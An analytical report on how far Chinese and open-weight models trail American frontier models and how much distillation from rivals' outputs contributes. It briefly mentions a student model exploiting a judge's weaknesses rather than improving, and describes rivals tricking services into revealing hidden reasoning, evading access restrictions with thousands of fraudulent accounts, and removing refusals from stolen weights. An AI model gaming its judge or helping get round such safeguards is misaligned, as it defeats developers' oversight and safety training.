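| UK AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 5 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, not eight. In CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro scored 96 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, the same as GPT-5.5. But it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another programming language, and 46 to 79 on a set of abstract puzzles. A test on which both models score nearly full marks can't show a gap, so a developer that reports many such tests will appear close behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

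Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed the leaders varied even more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best American models at building the visible part of websites, and analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". An estimate of weeks is defensible. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Kimi K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's rankings. If Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first public model to beat it, Kimi K3 was 37 days behind when it appeared on 16 July. Raschka gets 95 days by using a different Artificial Analysis index and counting to the release of Kimi K3's weights.

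A model that leads at websites can be well behind at other work. Mozilla found Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional tasks such as reports and analysis. In Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, a 92-point lead means that judges should prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, deliberately or not, so that its scores overstate how well it performs in ordinary use. Zhipu said that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which would have put it two months behind at most. CAISI built its own benchmark, PortBench, and has never published it, so nobody could have trained on its questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, against 61 for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was four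 months old.

This doesn't prove that Zhipu tuned its model to the public tests, since GLM-5.2 may just be poor at translating programs. American developers have the same incentive to tune, and tuning shortens the measured lag only if followers do more of it. Testers can also overstate the lag. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

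Some estimates of the lag differ only because they start or stop counting on different days. DeepSeek's preview of R1 came 69 days after o1-preview, but Raschka gives R1 a lag of 130 days because he counts to the release of the weights. The comparisons involving GLM-5.3 were also made at different times. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in Zhipu's own tests the model had beaten the best public American models on one cybersecurity benchmark. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, likened it to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced five months before. In October, Epoch published its figure of six to seven months, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as a comparison between the best open model at the time and the closed models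 of six to seven months earlier. Up to two months of Epoch's figure may therefore have built up after Zhipu announced GLM-5.3.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem. On the Chrome exploitation test, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21, GPT-5.5 at 41 and the restricted Mythos Preview at 57. Including Mythos Preview widens the gap from about 20 points to 36. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. Followers have unreleased models too. Raschka's method ignores even the weeks when Moonshot was serving Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers but had not yet released the weights.

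The lag of open-weight models differs from the lag of Chinese models, because Ergo is American and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. The two lags were close in spring 2026. A preview version of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the open Kimi K2.6, which came out on the same day. But Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. If other Chinese developers follow, the lag of open models will overstate how far China is behind.

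American companies also trail one another, so the closest rival to a company trying to stay ahead may be another American company nearby. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google's best model had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index by late October. Less than two weeks later, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the same Anthropic model on Artificial Analysis's index. Because the indexes differ, these results don't show that Google and Moonshot are equal.

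### Has the lag changed since 2024?

Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. Epoch's average gap for open models rose from three months and about 7 points in October 2025 to four months and 8 points the following May. By 1 September 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, Mozilla found a gap of 5 points on the same index. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a new record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A gap measured just after a follower's release will nearly always look smaller than one measured just after the leader's.

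The evidence of narrowing is better in cybersecurity. UK AISI's internal tests put open models six to ten months behind for most of 2025 and four to seven months behind in July 2026. By then, open models had matched the closed frontier of February but not the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, so the lag could have widened again. It apparently did not, since AISI said in December that the gap had broadly held.

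In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that a single trend line hides a repeating pattern. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, one company's advance puts it ahead, and then others work out what it did and catch up. They tested each era's models on benchmarks from that era and found that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Three eras give only two halvings, which is thin evidence for a general rule. The catch-up time is also only the time taken to match the first closed model of each era, and by then the leader has usually made further progress.

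Some people closer to the work think followers are losing ground. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". But Epoch thinks the gap had changed little by April 2026. For general ability, I think the published figures show only a lag of two to six months that has fluctuated since 2024.

### Why a lag can stay the same

The leading American companies have much more compute than their followers, so one might expect them to pull further ahead every year. A simple model shows why they might not. Let *G* be the capability gap. The leader improves by *a* units a month and the follower improves by *b* units through its own work. The follower also closes a share *d* of the gap each month thanks to spillovers, such as published methods, the leader's outputs and people who change jobs. The gap then changes at the rate

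d*G*/d*t* = *a* − *b* − *d* × *G*.

When the gap *G* is small, the follower has little to copy and the leader pulls away. As the gap widens, copying a share *d* of it each month yields more units. The gap stops changing when copying makes up for the whole difference in speed, which happens when *d* × *G* = *a* − *b*, or *G* = (*a* − *b*) ÷ *d*. Dividing this by the leader's speed *a* gives the lag in months.

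The inputs below are invented and do not describe any real company.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *d* | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 units | 6 months |
| Spillovers halved | 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 12 units | 12 months |
| Leader twice as fast | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 16 units | 8 months |
| Both twice as fast | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 12 units | 6 months |

If the leader doubles its speed, perhaps by using AI to do its research, its advantage in ability grows from 6 units to 16, but its lead in time grows by only two months. Measuring the lead only in time would therefore miss most of the change. In this model the lag cannot settle above 1 ÷ *d*, or ten months when *d* is 0.1, however fast the leader goes. Only reducing spillovers can raise that limit.

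A restriction also takes time to have its full effect. If a government halved *d* overnight, the gap would grow from 6 units to about 8.7 after one year and about 10.2 after two, and would eventually approach 12. A study of export controls or access limits covering only the first year would therefore measure less than half of their eventual effect.

The weakest assumption is that the follower can always absorb the same share of the gap. It may lack the compute to use everything it learns, or the leader may stop selling its best models. If the follower can gain at most 0.5 units a month from spillovers, while the leader's own work advances 0.6 units a month faster than the follower's own work, the gap grows by at least 0.1 units every month.

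## What can a rival learn from a model's outputs?

A leading company sells its model's outputs, which makes them unusual among the spillovers that help followers keep pace. How much a rival's model improves from training on them depends on how much of the leading model's reasoning the rival can see and on what the rival's model could already do.

### The original method

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. A large model is slow and expensive to run, so a developer trains a smaller one to behave like it. Toner gives the example of Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from larger Gemini models to give customers a faster, cheaper option.

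Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, written while they worked at Google. They noted that an image classifier gives a probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A good classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake the car for a carrot. The small probabilities reflect which things the classifier treats as similar, and a student that learns them picks up some of the teacher's ability to classify new pictures.

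The classifier gives each option *i* a score *zᵢ* and then converts the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* ÷ *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* ÷ *T*).

The temperature, *T*, is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, so those of unlikely options become large enough to affect training. The scores in this example are invented, and the student has not yet learned to distinguish trucks from carrots.

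| Option | Teacher's score | Teacher at *T* = 1 | Teacher at *T* = 5 | Student at *T* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 8 | 99.3% | 66.5% | 38% |
| Garbage truck | 3 | 0.7% | 24.5% | 31% |
| Carrot | −2 | 0.005% | 9.0% | 31% |

Training changes the student's score for each option in proportion to the difference between the two models' probabilities. The difference is 22 percentage points for the carrot and 6.5 for the truck, so training lowers the carrot's score more than three times as much. If the student had only the correct label, "BMW", the target for both wrong answers would be zero and training would lower their scores equally.

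Hinton and colleagues got their best results by combining both kinds of target. If *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the raised temperature, and *c* is the probability that the student gives the correct answer at a temperature of 1, the quantity to minimise is

loss = *w* × *T*² × (−Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*) + (1 − *w*) × (−log *c*).

The weight *w* is usually well above one half, so the teacher's probabilities count for more than the label. Raising the temperature to *T* shrinks the adjustments from the first part by a factor of about *T*², and multiplying that part by *T*² restores the balance.

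On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the smaller network to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training pictures. After they corrected one setting, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

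### What is left when only text is visible

A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Customers usually see only the pick. In the example above, a customer would see "BMW" 99 times in a hundred and have to ask about 22,000 times to expect a single "carrot". Lambert's Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the original method therefore can't be used through the leading companies' commercial services.

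According to the RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, people now use "distillation" more loosely, for training on a stronger model's outputs of any kind. *SODA* (2026) describes the standard procedure for a closed teacher such as GPT-5 or Claude. The rival collects prompts and the teacher's answers, then trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time. The loss for each token is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token. This loss counts the teacher's token as the only right one, even where the teacher gave another token almost the same probability.

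A rival can learn more from a model by asking for more than its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes people asking a model to give the reasoning behind its answers, to criticise and improve another model's reasoning, or to explain how it would grade an answer, all of which honest customers also do.

Training sets have grown mainly because the answers have become longer. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, according to RLHF Book. OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average example grew from roughly 190 tokens, the length of a short reply, to more than 8,000, the length of a long piece of reasoning.

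### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Within months of ChatGPT's release, several groups had trained open models on its answers and reported that these models were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim at Berkeley in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained three models with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that people had posted online.

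About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-weight model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores for coding and general knowledge did not improve either.

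The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, the model produced a list in 13 per cent of the cases where ChatGPT did, and after training in 81 per cent. Its answers were fluent and confident, so raters who did not know a subject missed the errors. GPT-4, which Gudibande and colleagues also used as a judge, rated the answers just as favourably.

Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs written by ChatGPT in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. They concluded that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability and that a rival would gain more from building a stronger base model than from collecting more conversations. They expected that companies with a large lead in pretraining would be hard to imitate, but that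 it would be much easier to copy those that relied on special post-training data.

Two limits of the experiment turned out to matter. The imitators were trained on ChatGPT's replies, which contained very little long reasoning because ChatGPT did not yet produce it. They also learned only by copying, and Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that a rival might do better by using the stronger model to guide reinforcement learning.

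### Training on reasoning traces

DeepSeek ran the best-known test of learning from traces in January 2025, using its own model, R1, as the teacher. It trained six smaller open models on 800,000 samples of R1's output, without reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these scores, in per cent, for the four students based on Alibaba's Qwen. AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

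| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics, although GPT-4o had been one of OpenAI's main products the year before. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's traces. After more than 10,000 training steps, it scored 47.0 on AIME, against 72.6 for the distilled version.

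The advantage isn't always so large. Averaged over four tests, DeepSeek's distilled model scored 71.55 against 58.45 for the version trained without a teacher, but in a similar comparison by Mistral the distilled model led by only 60.71 to 58.91, according to *Scale or Reason?* (2025). These comparisons also leave out the cost of training the teacher, which a follower avoids only if somebody else has already paid it.

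Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, but a rival can get some of the benefit with far fewer. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's distilled models with Qwen models trained on only 1,000 carefully chosen reasoning traces. At 32 billion parameters, the model trained on 1,000 traces scored 87 per cent on MATH, against 91 for DeepSeek's, and the two scored equally on GPQA. On the harder AIME problems, it scored 37 per cent against 83. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained on 1,000 traces was far behind even on MATH, with 43 per cent against 82. A capable model apparently needs only a few demonstrations to start reasoning at length on moderately hard problems, but a weaker model or a harder problem needs many more.

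DeepSeek could see R1's full reasoning, but rivals of American companies normally cannot see the full reasoning of those companies' models. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider could gain by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on the outputs of three commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They measured the Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on MATH, and averaged the results over three training runs.

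| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini's reasoning | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude's reasoning | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT's reasoning | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Allouah and colleagues describe the reasoning that commercial models show as summaries, so a student model can evidently still learn something when the full traces are hidden. They also cite work on training a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from summaries and answers. Lambert is more doubtful that summaries are useful. In *How distillation is used today*, he argues that developers get their data by tricking a service into showing the actual reasoning, and that without it the data would be very hard to train on.

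The jump on GSM8K is less dramatic than it looks, because the untuned model had never learned to answer questions reliably, and a student model trained only on final answers never practises writing out the steps. Worked solutions written by schoolteachers might have produced some of the same gain. On MATH, students trained with the reasoning scored one to five points higher than those trained on final answers alone.

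The student's size alone does not explain those small gains, because DeepSeek's smallest student had half as many weights and scored 83.9 per cent on a version of MATH. DeepSeek's student had a different base model and was trained on 800,000 samples, while Allouah and colleagues used about 5,000 training problems from each set. How much a student gains from good reasoning depends heavily on its pretraining, which is consistent with Gudibande's conclusion.

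### Using the teacher as a judge

A student model that learns only by copying trains on text the teacher model wrote. When it generates its own text, it makes mistakes the teacher would not have made, and its training data doesn't show how to continue from them. Researchers call this exposure bias. To correct it, the student needs feedback on its own attempts.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how to do this with a closed teacher. The student answers each question several times, and the developer uses guidance from the teacher's text to score the attempts for reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the developer asks the teacher to grade each attempt and uses the grade as the reward.

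Having a judge grade every attempt would require many requests, about 5.3 million for R1-Zero, whose training used 512 attempts at each of 10,400 steps. A developer can reduce that number by collecting a smaller set of judgements and training a reward model on them, as DeepSeek did for R1.

The judge can also be a model trained alongside the student. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft trained a judge to distinguish a student's answers from GPT-5-Chat's, while the student learned to make its answers harder to distinguish. The student, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, became comparable to GPT-5-Chat on a test of everyday conversation. But GPT-4o did the scoring, and the test conversations came from the same collection as the training ones. Since Gudibande's imitation models had fooled GPT-4 with style alone, the result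 is weak evidence that the student matched GPT-5-Chat in knowledge or reasoning.

A student can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses instead of improving. Because of this risk, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. In mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, a follower doesn't need a judge.

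### Skills and facts

Most tests require both knowledge and reasoning, so it is difficult to tell which of them a student model has learned from its teacher. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated the two with an artificial arithmetic. They filled 25 tables with random digits, where each table turns a pair of digits into a third. The entries served as the knowledge, because they follow no rule and a model can only memorise them. The reasoning skill was combining several lookups in the right order, for example looking up *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, then combining the two results.

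In one experiment, small language models learned 20 of the tables and how to use them in a simple sequence. Copies of these models became teachers by learning either the other five tables or the branching calculations. Each student then trained on its own attempts, using the probabilities its teacher would have given to every token.

The skill transferred well. Students solved 79 per cent of branching calculations with arrangements they had never seen, compared with 0.7 per cent for students whose teacher lacked the skill. But only 13 per cent of answers about the new tables were right. Tang and Yang found a similar difference using real questions. A student that learned from a mathematics teacher improved from 17.4 to 23.9 per cent on competition problems. One that learned from a teacher of recent facts fell from 11.3 to 9.6 per cent, although its teacher scored 84.6 per cent.

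The paper's title is too strong, however, because the result depended on the loss function. Tang and Yang's standard method weights each possible token by the probability that the student already gives it. If the student hasn't learned a fact, it gives the right answer almost no probability, and training barely raises that probability. When they weighted the tokens by the teacher's probabilities instead, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11 to 54 per cent in one model and from 33 to 94 in another.

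A rival that sees only text can't use either method exactly, but ordinary training on the teacher's answers approximates the second, because the teacher's choices determine which tokens the student trains on. The student can therefore learn facts from text, as Gudibande's narrow experiment also showed, but only facts that appear in the answers. It can apply a method of reasoning to problems that nobody asked the teacher about, but it can't work out an unfamiliar date or a drug's side effects that way. To copy a leading model's general knowledge, a rival would need to ask an enormous number of questions, and it could get much of that knowledge more cheaply by pretraining on the internet.

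Whether an imitator learns safety training also seems to depend on what the copied outputs cover. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitators became less toxic because the conversations included ChatGPT's refusals. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models distilled for coding keep the teacher's coding ability but learn little or none of its safety training. Both can be true, since programming solutions contain few refusals to copy.

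### How a student's size and training limit it

The smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1 kept 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 47 per cent of its score on GPQA, where guessing among four answers would score 25 out of 100. A small model has less room for facts, and a narrow benchmark can fail to measure what it has lost. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on questions that need a lot of knowledge, even though people comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger one only 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI thinks distillation could let a developer get very close to a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, but it considers the evidence patchy. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the one it was distilled from could keep the same range of abilities.

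Distillation can also make a good student model worse. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) used teachers' reasoning traces to train Qwen models that Alibaba had already post-trained. Most of the students then did worse on five mathematics benchmarks. Earlier studies had missed this because they compared distilled students only with one another. Kajitsuka and colleagues also chose 15 other reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by at least 30 points. Distillation helped consistently on ten or eleven of these, depending on the pair of teachers.

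These results suggest that indiscriminate copying could harm a developer that is already close to the leader, and that such a developer would benefit most from using a stronger model on the tasks where that model is well ahead. But the students in all of these experiments had at most 70 billion weights, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion. Researchers outside the companies can rarely afford to distil into a model that size, so these experiments are much better evidence about which abilities transfer than about how many months a leading follower gains.

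### Passing the teacher

A student model trained only to imitate its teacher has little basis for surpassing it. The student's loss is lowest when it reproduces the teacher's probabilities, including those that lead to the teacher's mistakes. Gudibande and colleagues describe the copied model's abilities as a rough upper bound on the copy's.

A follower can get somewhat past that bound if it has other information. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a model on all of R1's answers to 920 old competition problems, 85.4 per cent of which were correct. Anyone with the answer key could have removed the 130 or so wrong answers, making the training data more accurate than the teacher. A follower can also combine several teachers with different strengths. Neither approach supplies an answer to a problem that no teacher has solved.

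The student may also have abilities that the teacher lacks. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a stronger model learned from a small model specialised in mathematics. Although this training covered only mathematics, the stronger model's score on a set of hard science questions rose from 38.9 to 56.5, above the specialist's 51.8. The student presumably already knew the science and learned from the specialist how to reason with it. This is encouraging for a follower with strong pretraining and weak post-training, but it doesn't show that copying can give a model abilities that neither it nor its teacher already has.

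Imitation works least well on long tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program. The model has to run commands, read the output and decide what to do next, perhaps a hundred times. If a student gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from an error, it will finish 90 per cent of ten-step tasks but only 37 per cent of hundred-step tasks. Transcripts of the teacher's successes contain few examples of how to recover from errors that only the student makes.

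To learn that, the student needs to practise through reinforcement learning. Developers build environments for this, such as a copy of a software project with a hidden fault and tests that pass once the model has fixed it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains in ability come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Zyphra distils from other models because, the developer says, it is much cheaper and less trouble than hiring people to write examples.

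Lambert largely agrees. He says a typical set of distilled examples has around a million prompts. In *How distillation is used today*, he writes that the prompts are often the hardest part to obtain, especially those with environments designed for later reinforcement learning. A teacher model's answers don't include such environments, although a rival could ask a strong model to help write them.

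Chinese developers do a lot of reinforcement learning themselves. Zhipu put its GLM-5 model through separate rounds of it for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, according to Lambert's survey of published training methods. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on coding, images, reasoning and agent tasks together. Both models had first learned from written examples, the stage at which another company's outputs are most useful.

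Developers also distil their own models during training, with full access to the probabilities. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes companies training several specialist models by reinforcement learning and then distilling them into one, or using an earlier version of a model to restore abilities that later training had damaged. A company that hides its probabilities from customers can therefore still use the original method of distilling from probabilities, while its rivals must train on text.

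### Outputs compared with weights

DeepSeek released both R1's weights and the models distilled from it, so the copies can be compared directly with the original. The best distilled Qwen model scored seven points lower than R1 on AIME and nine points lower on GPQA, and it reached those scores only because Alibaba had already pretrained its base model. But it was about 21 times smaller than R1, so it needed much less memory.

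Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but can't be used to steal an entire model. Distillation only partly copies the abilities covered by the distiller's questions, whereas stolen weights include abilities that nobody would have thought to ask about. This difference matters most for broad knowledge and long tasks, which are the hardest to copy from text.

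Someone with the weights can also do things that no customer can. They can read the model's full reasoning and the probability it assigns to every possible next token, which makes the original form of distillation possible, and no company can cut off their access for querying the model too much. They can train the model not to refuse dangerous requests. They can start their own reinforcement learning from the leader's level of ability, whereas a distiller must first bring its own model up to that level.

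Distilling a model gives a rival practice at building models that it would not get from just running a stolen one, because it has to choose the questions, clean the answers and run its own reinforcement learning.

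## How much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation?

American companies have reported how much text Chinese developers collected from their models, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much that text improved the Chinese models. Estimates vary widely, and many come from people with a stake in the answer.

### The reported campaigns

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but in February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June it also accused Alibaba, which it linked to almost 25,000 more fraudulent accounts. The think tank SCSP collected these figures in October in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

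| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe rewording |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks, reasoning by agents |

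Alibaba's exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, which works out at about 640,000 a day.

Anthropic says it used network addresses and account data to identify the three developers in its February report with high confidence, and that in some cases other companies had seen activity by the same people. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

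SCSP points out that nobody has independently verified the counts. They could be too high, because businesses that resell access to Claude also have ordinary customers, and not all requests through them are necessarily part of a distillation campaign. Developers can also buy conversations that other people have had with an American model, which Anthropic's figures probably miss. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this practice as harder to stop than direct collection.

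OpenAI and Google made similar accusations in February. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Wildeford and Bearman write in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that OpenAI also described attempts to recreate its whole training pipeline. In January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

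Some Chinese models also generate replies that identify them as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. A model might learn to do this from a fairly small amount of text, though, so these replies are better evidence that distillation happened than that it helped much.

The White House made the same accusation in April, in a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities. It added that models developed this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and appear comparable only on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. If a model does outperform its supposed teacher at something, it probably got at least part of that ability elsewhere.

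Anthropic has the logs, so it knows more about the campaigns than its critics do. But it also sells the product that rivals are copying, and it has long supported export controls on chips. Anthropic argues that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show that the controls have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and taking them at scale requires advanced chips. It gave no measurement to support "significant part", even for MiniMax, whose campaign it watched from data collection to the model's launch.

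The Chinese government has an equally obvious interest in denying the charge, because Washington has threatened sanctions. Its commerce ministry has both denied the charge and defended distillation. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as an effort to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests. That may well be Washington's motive, but it doesn't affect whether the exchanges took place.

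### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and some benchmarks put it close to the best American models. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, to develop K3, and that it had built an internal platform for distilling American models. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist".

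*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) describes the reaction the next day. Several AI experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless", complained about the lack of evidence, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days if Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

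Xian's dates are doubtful. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 puts the interval at 37 days. The joke also responds to a claim that Kratsios hadn't made. Moonshot could have pretrained K3 long before Fable existed and added Fable's answers near the end of training. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model shows that a developer can start collecting answers from a new model within a day.

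Even so, Lambert thinks distillation from Fable probably had no effect on K3. Another model's answers are mostly a starting point for post-training, and 37 days leaves little time for the work that follows. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had suggested that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning, with the stronger model grading the weaker one's answers. Lambert replied that such grading is messy and wouldn't help much, and that Chinese developers couldn't afford to use Fable for it.

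Lambert's argument doesn't rule out that Moonshot distilled older Claude models. Anthropic had reported Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in February, five months before K3 appeared, so Moonshot had plenty of time to use them. A general accusation about Claude would therefore have been stronger than the one about Fable. Kratsios could also be right that Moonshot collected Fable's answers while working on K3, even if the answers made no noticeable difference to the finished model.

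The White House also alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, as Chris McGuire recounts in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. If both allegations are true, Moonshot had help from American chips as well as text from American models, and K3's scores don't show how much each contributed. Moonshot also did original work, such as adapting the Muon optimiser for large models.

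Shortly after K3's release, the independent researcher Gavin Leech published a rough breakdown of where its abilities came from. *America First*, an article in the newsletter mtslive, reproduces the breakdown with the caveat that Leech's confidence in the numbers is unknown. It also calls for someone to measure how much of each non-American model derives from the public abilities of American ones.

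### Why the contributions don't add up to 100 per cent

Such a measurement would be useful, but it is harder to define than it sounds. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate homegrown sources of Chinese capability from US-derived ones. The homegrown sources are domestic computing power, talent and data. The US-derived sources are distillation, smuggled chips, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers, and the help engineers get from using American models at work. Tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because its influence is plausibly large and it is comparatively easy to address.

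The two groups depend on each other, however. The Berkeley imitation experiments showed in 2023 that a student model with weak pretraining learns little from a good teacher. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test with neither teacher data nor much reinforcement learning, 50 with either one alone, and 80 with both. Without the teacher data, it would lose 30 of the 40 points it gained, so one could say that distillation accounts for three-quarters of the improvement. But it would lose the same 30 points without the reinforcement learning, so one could also credit reinforcement learning with three-quarters. Both figures are correct, even though they add up to 150 per cent of the gain.

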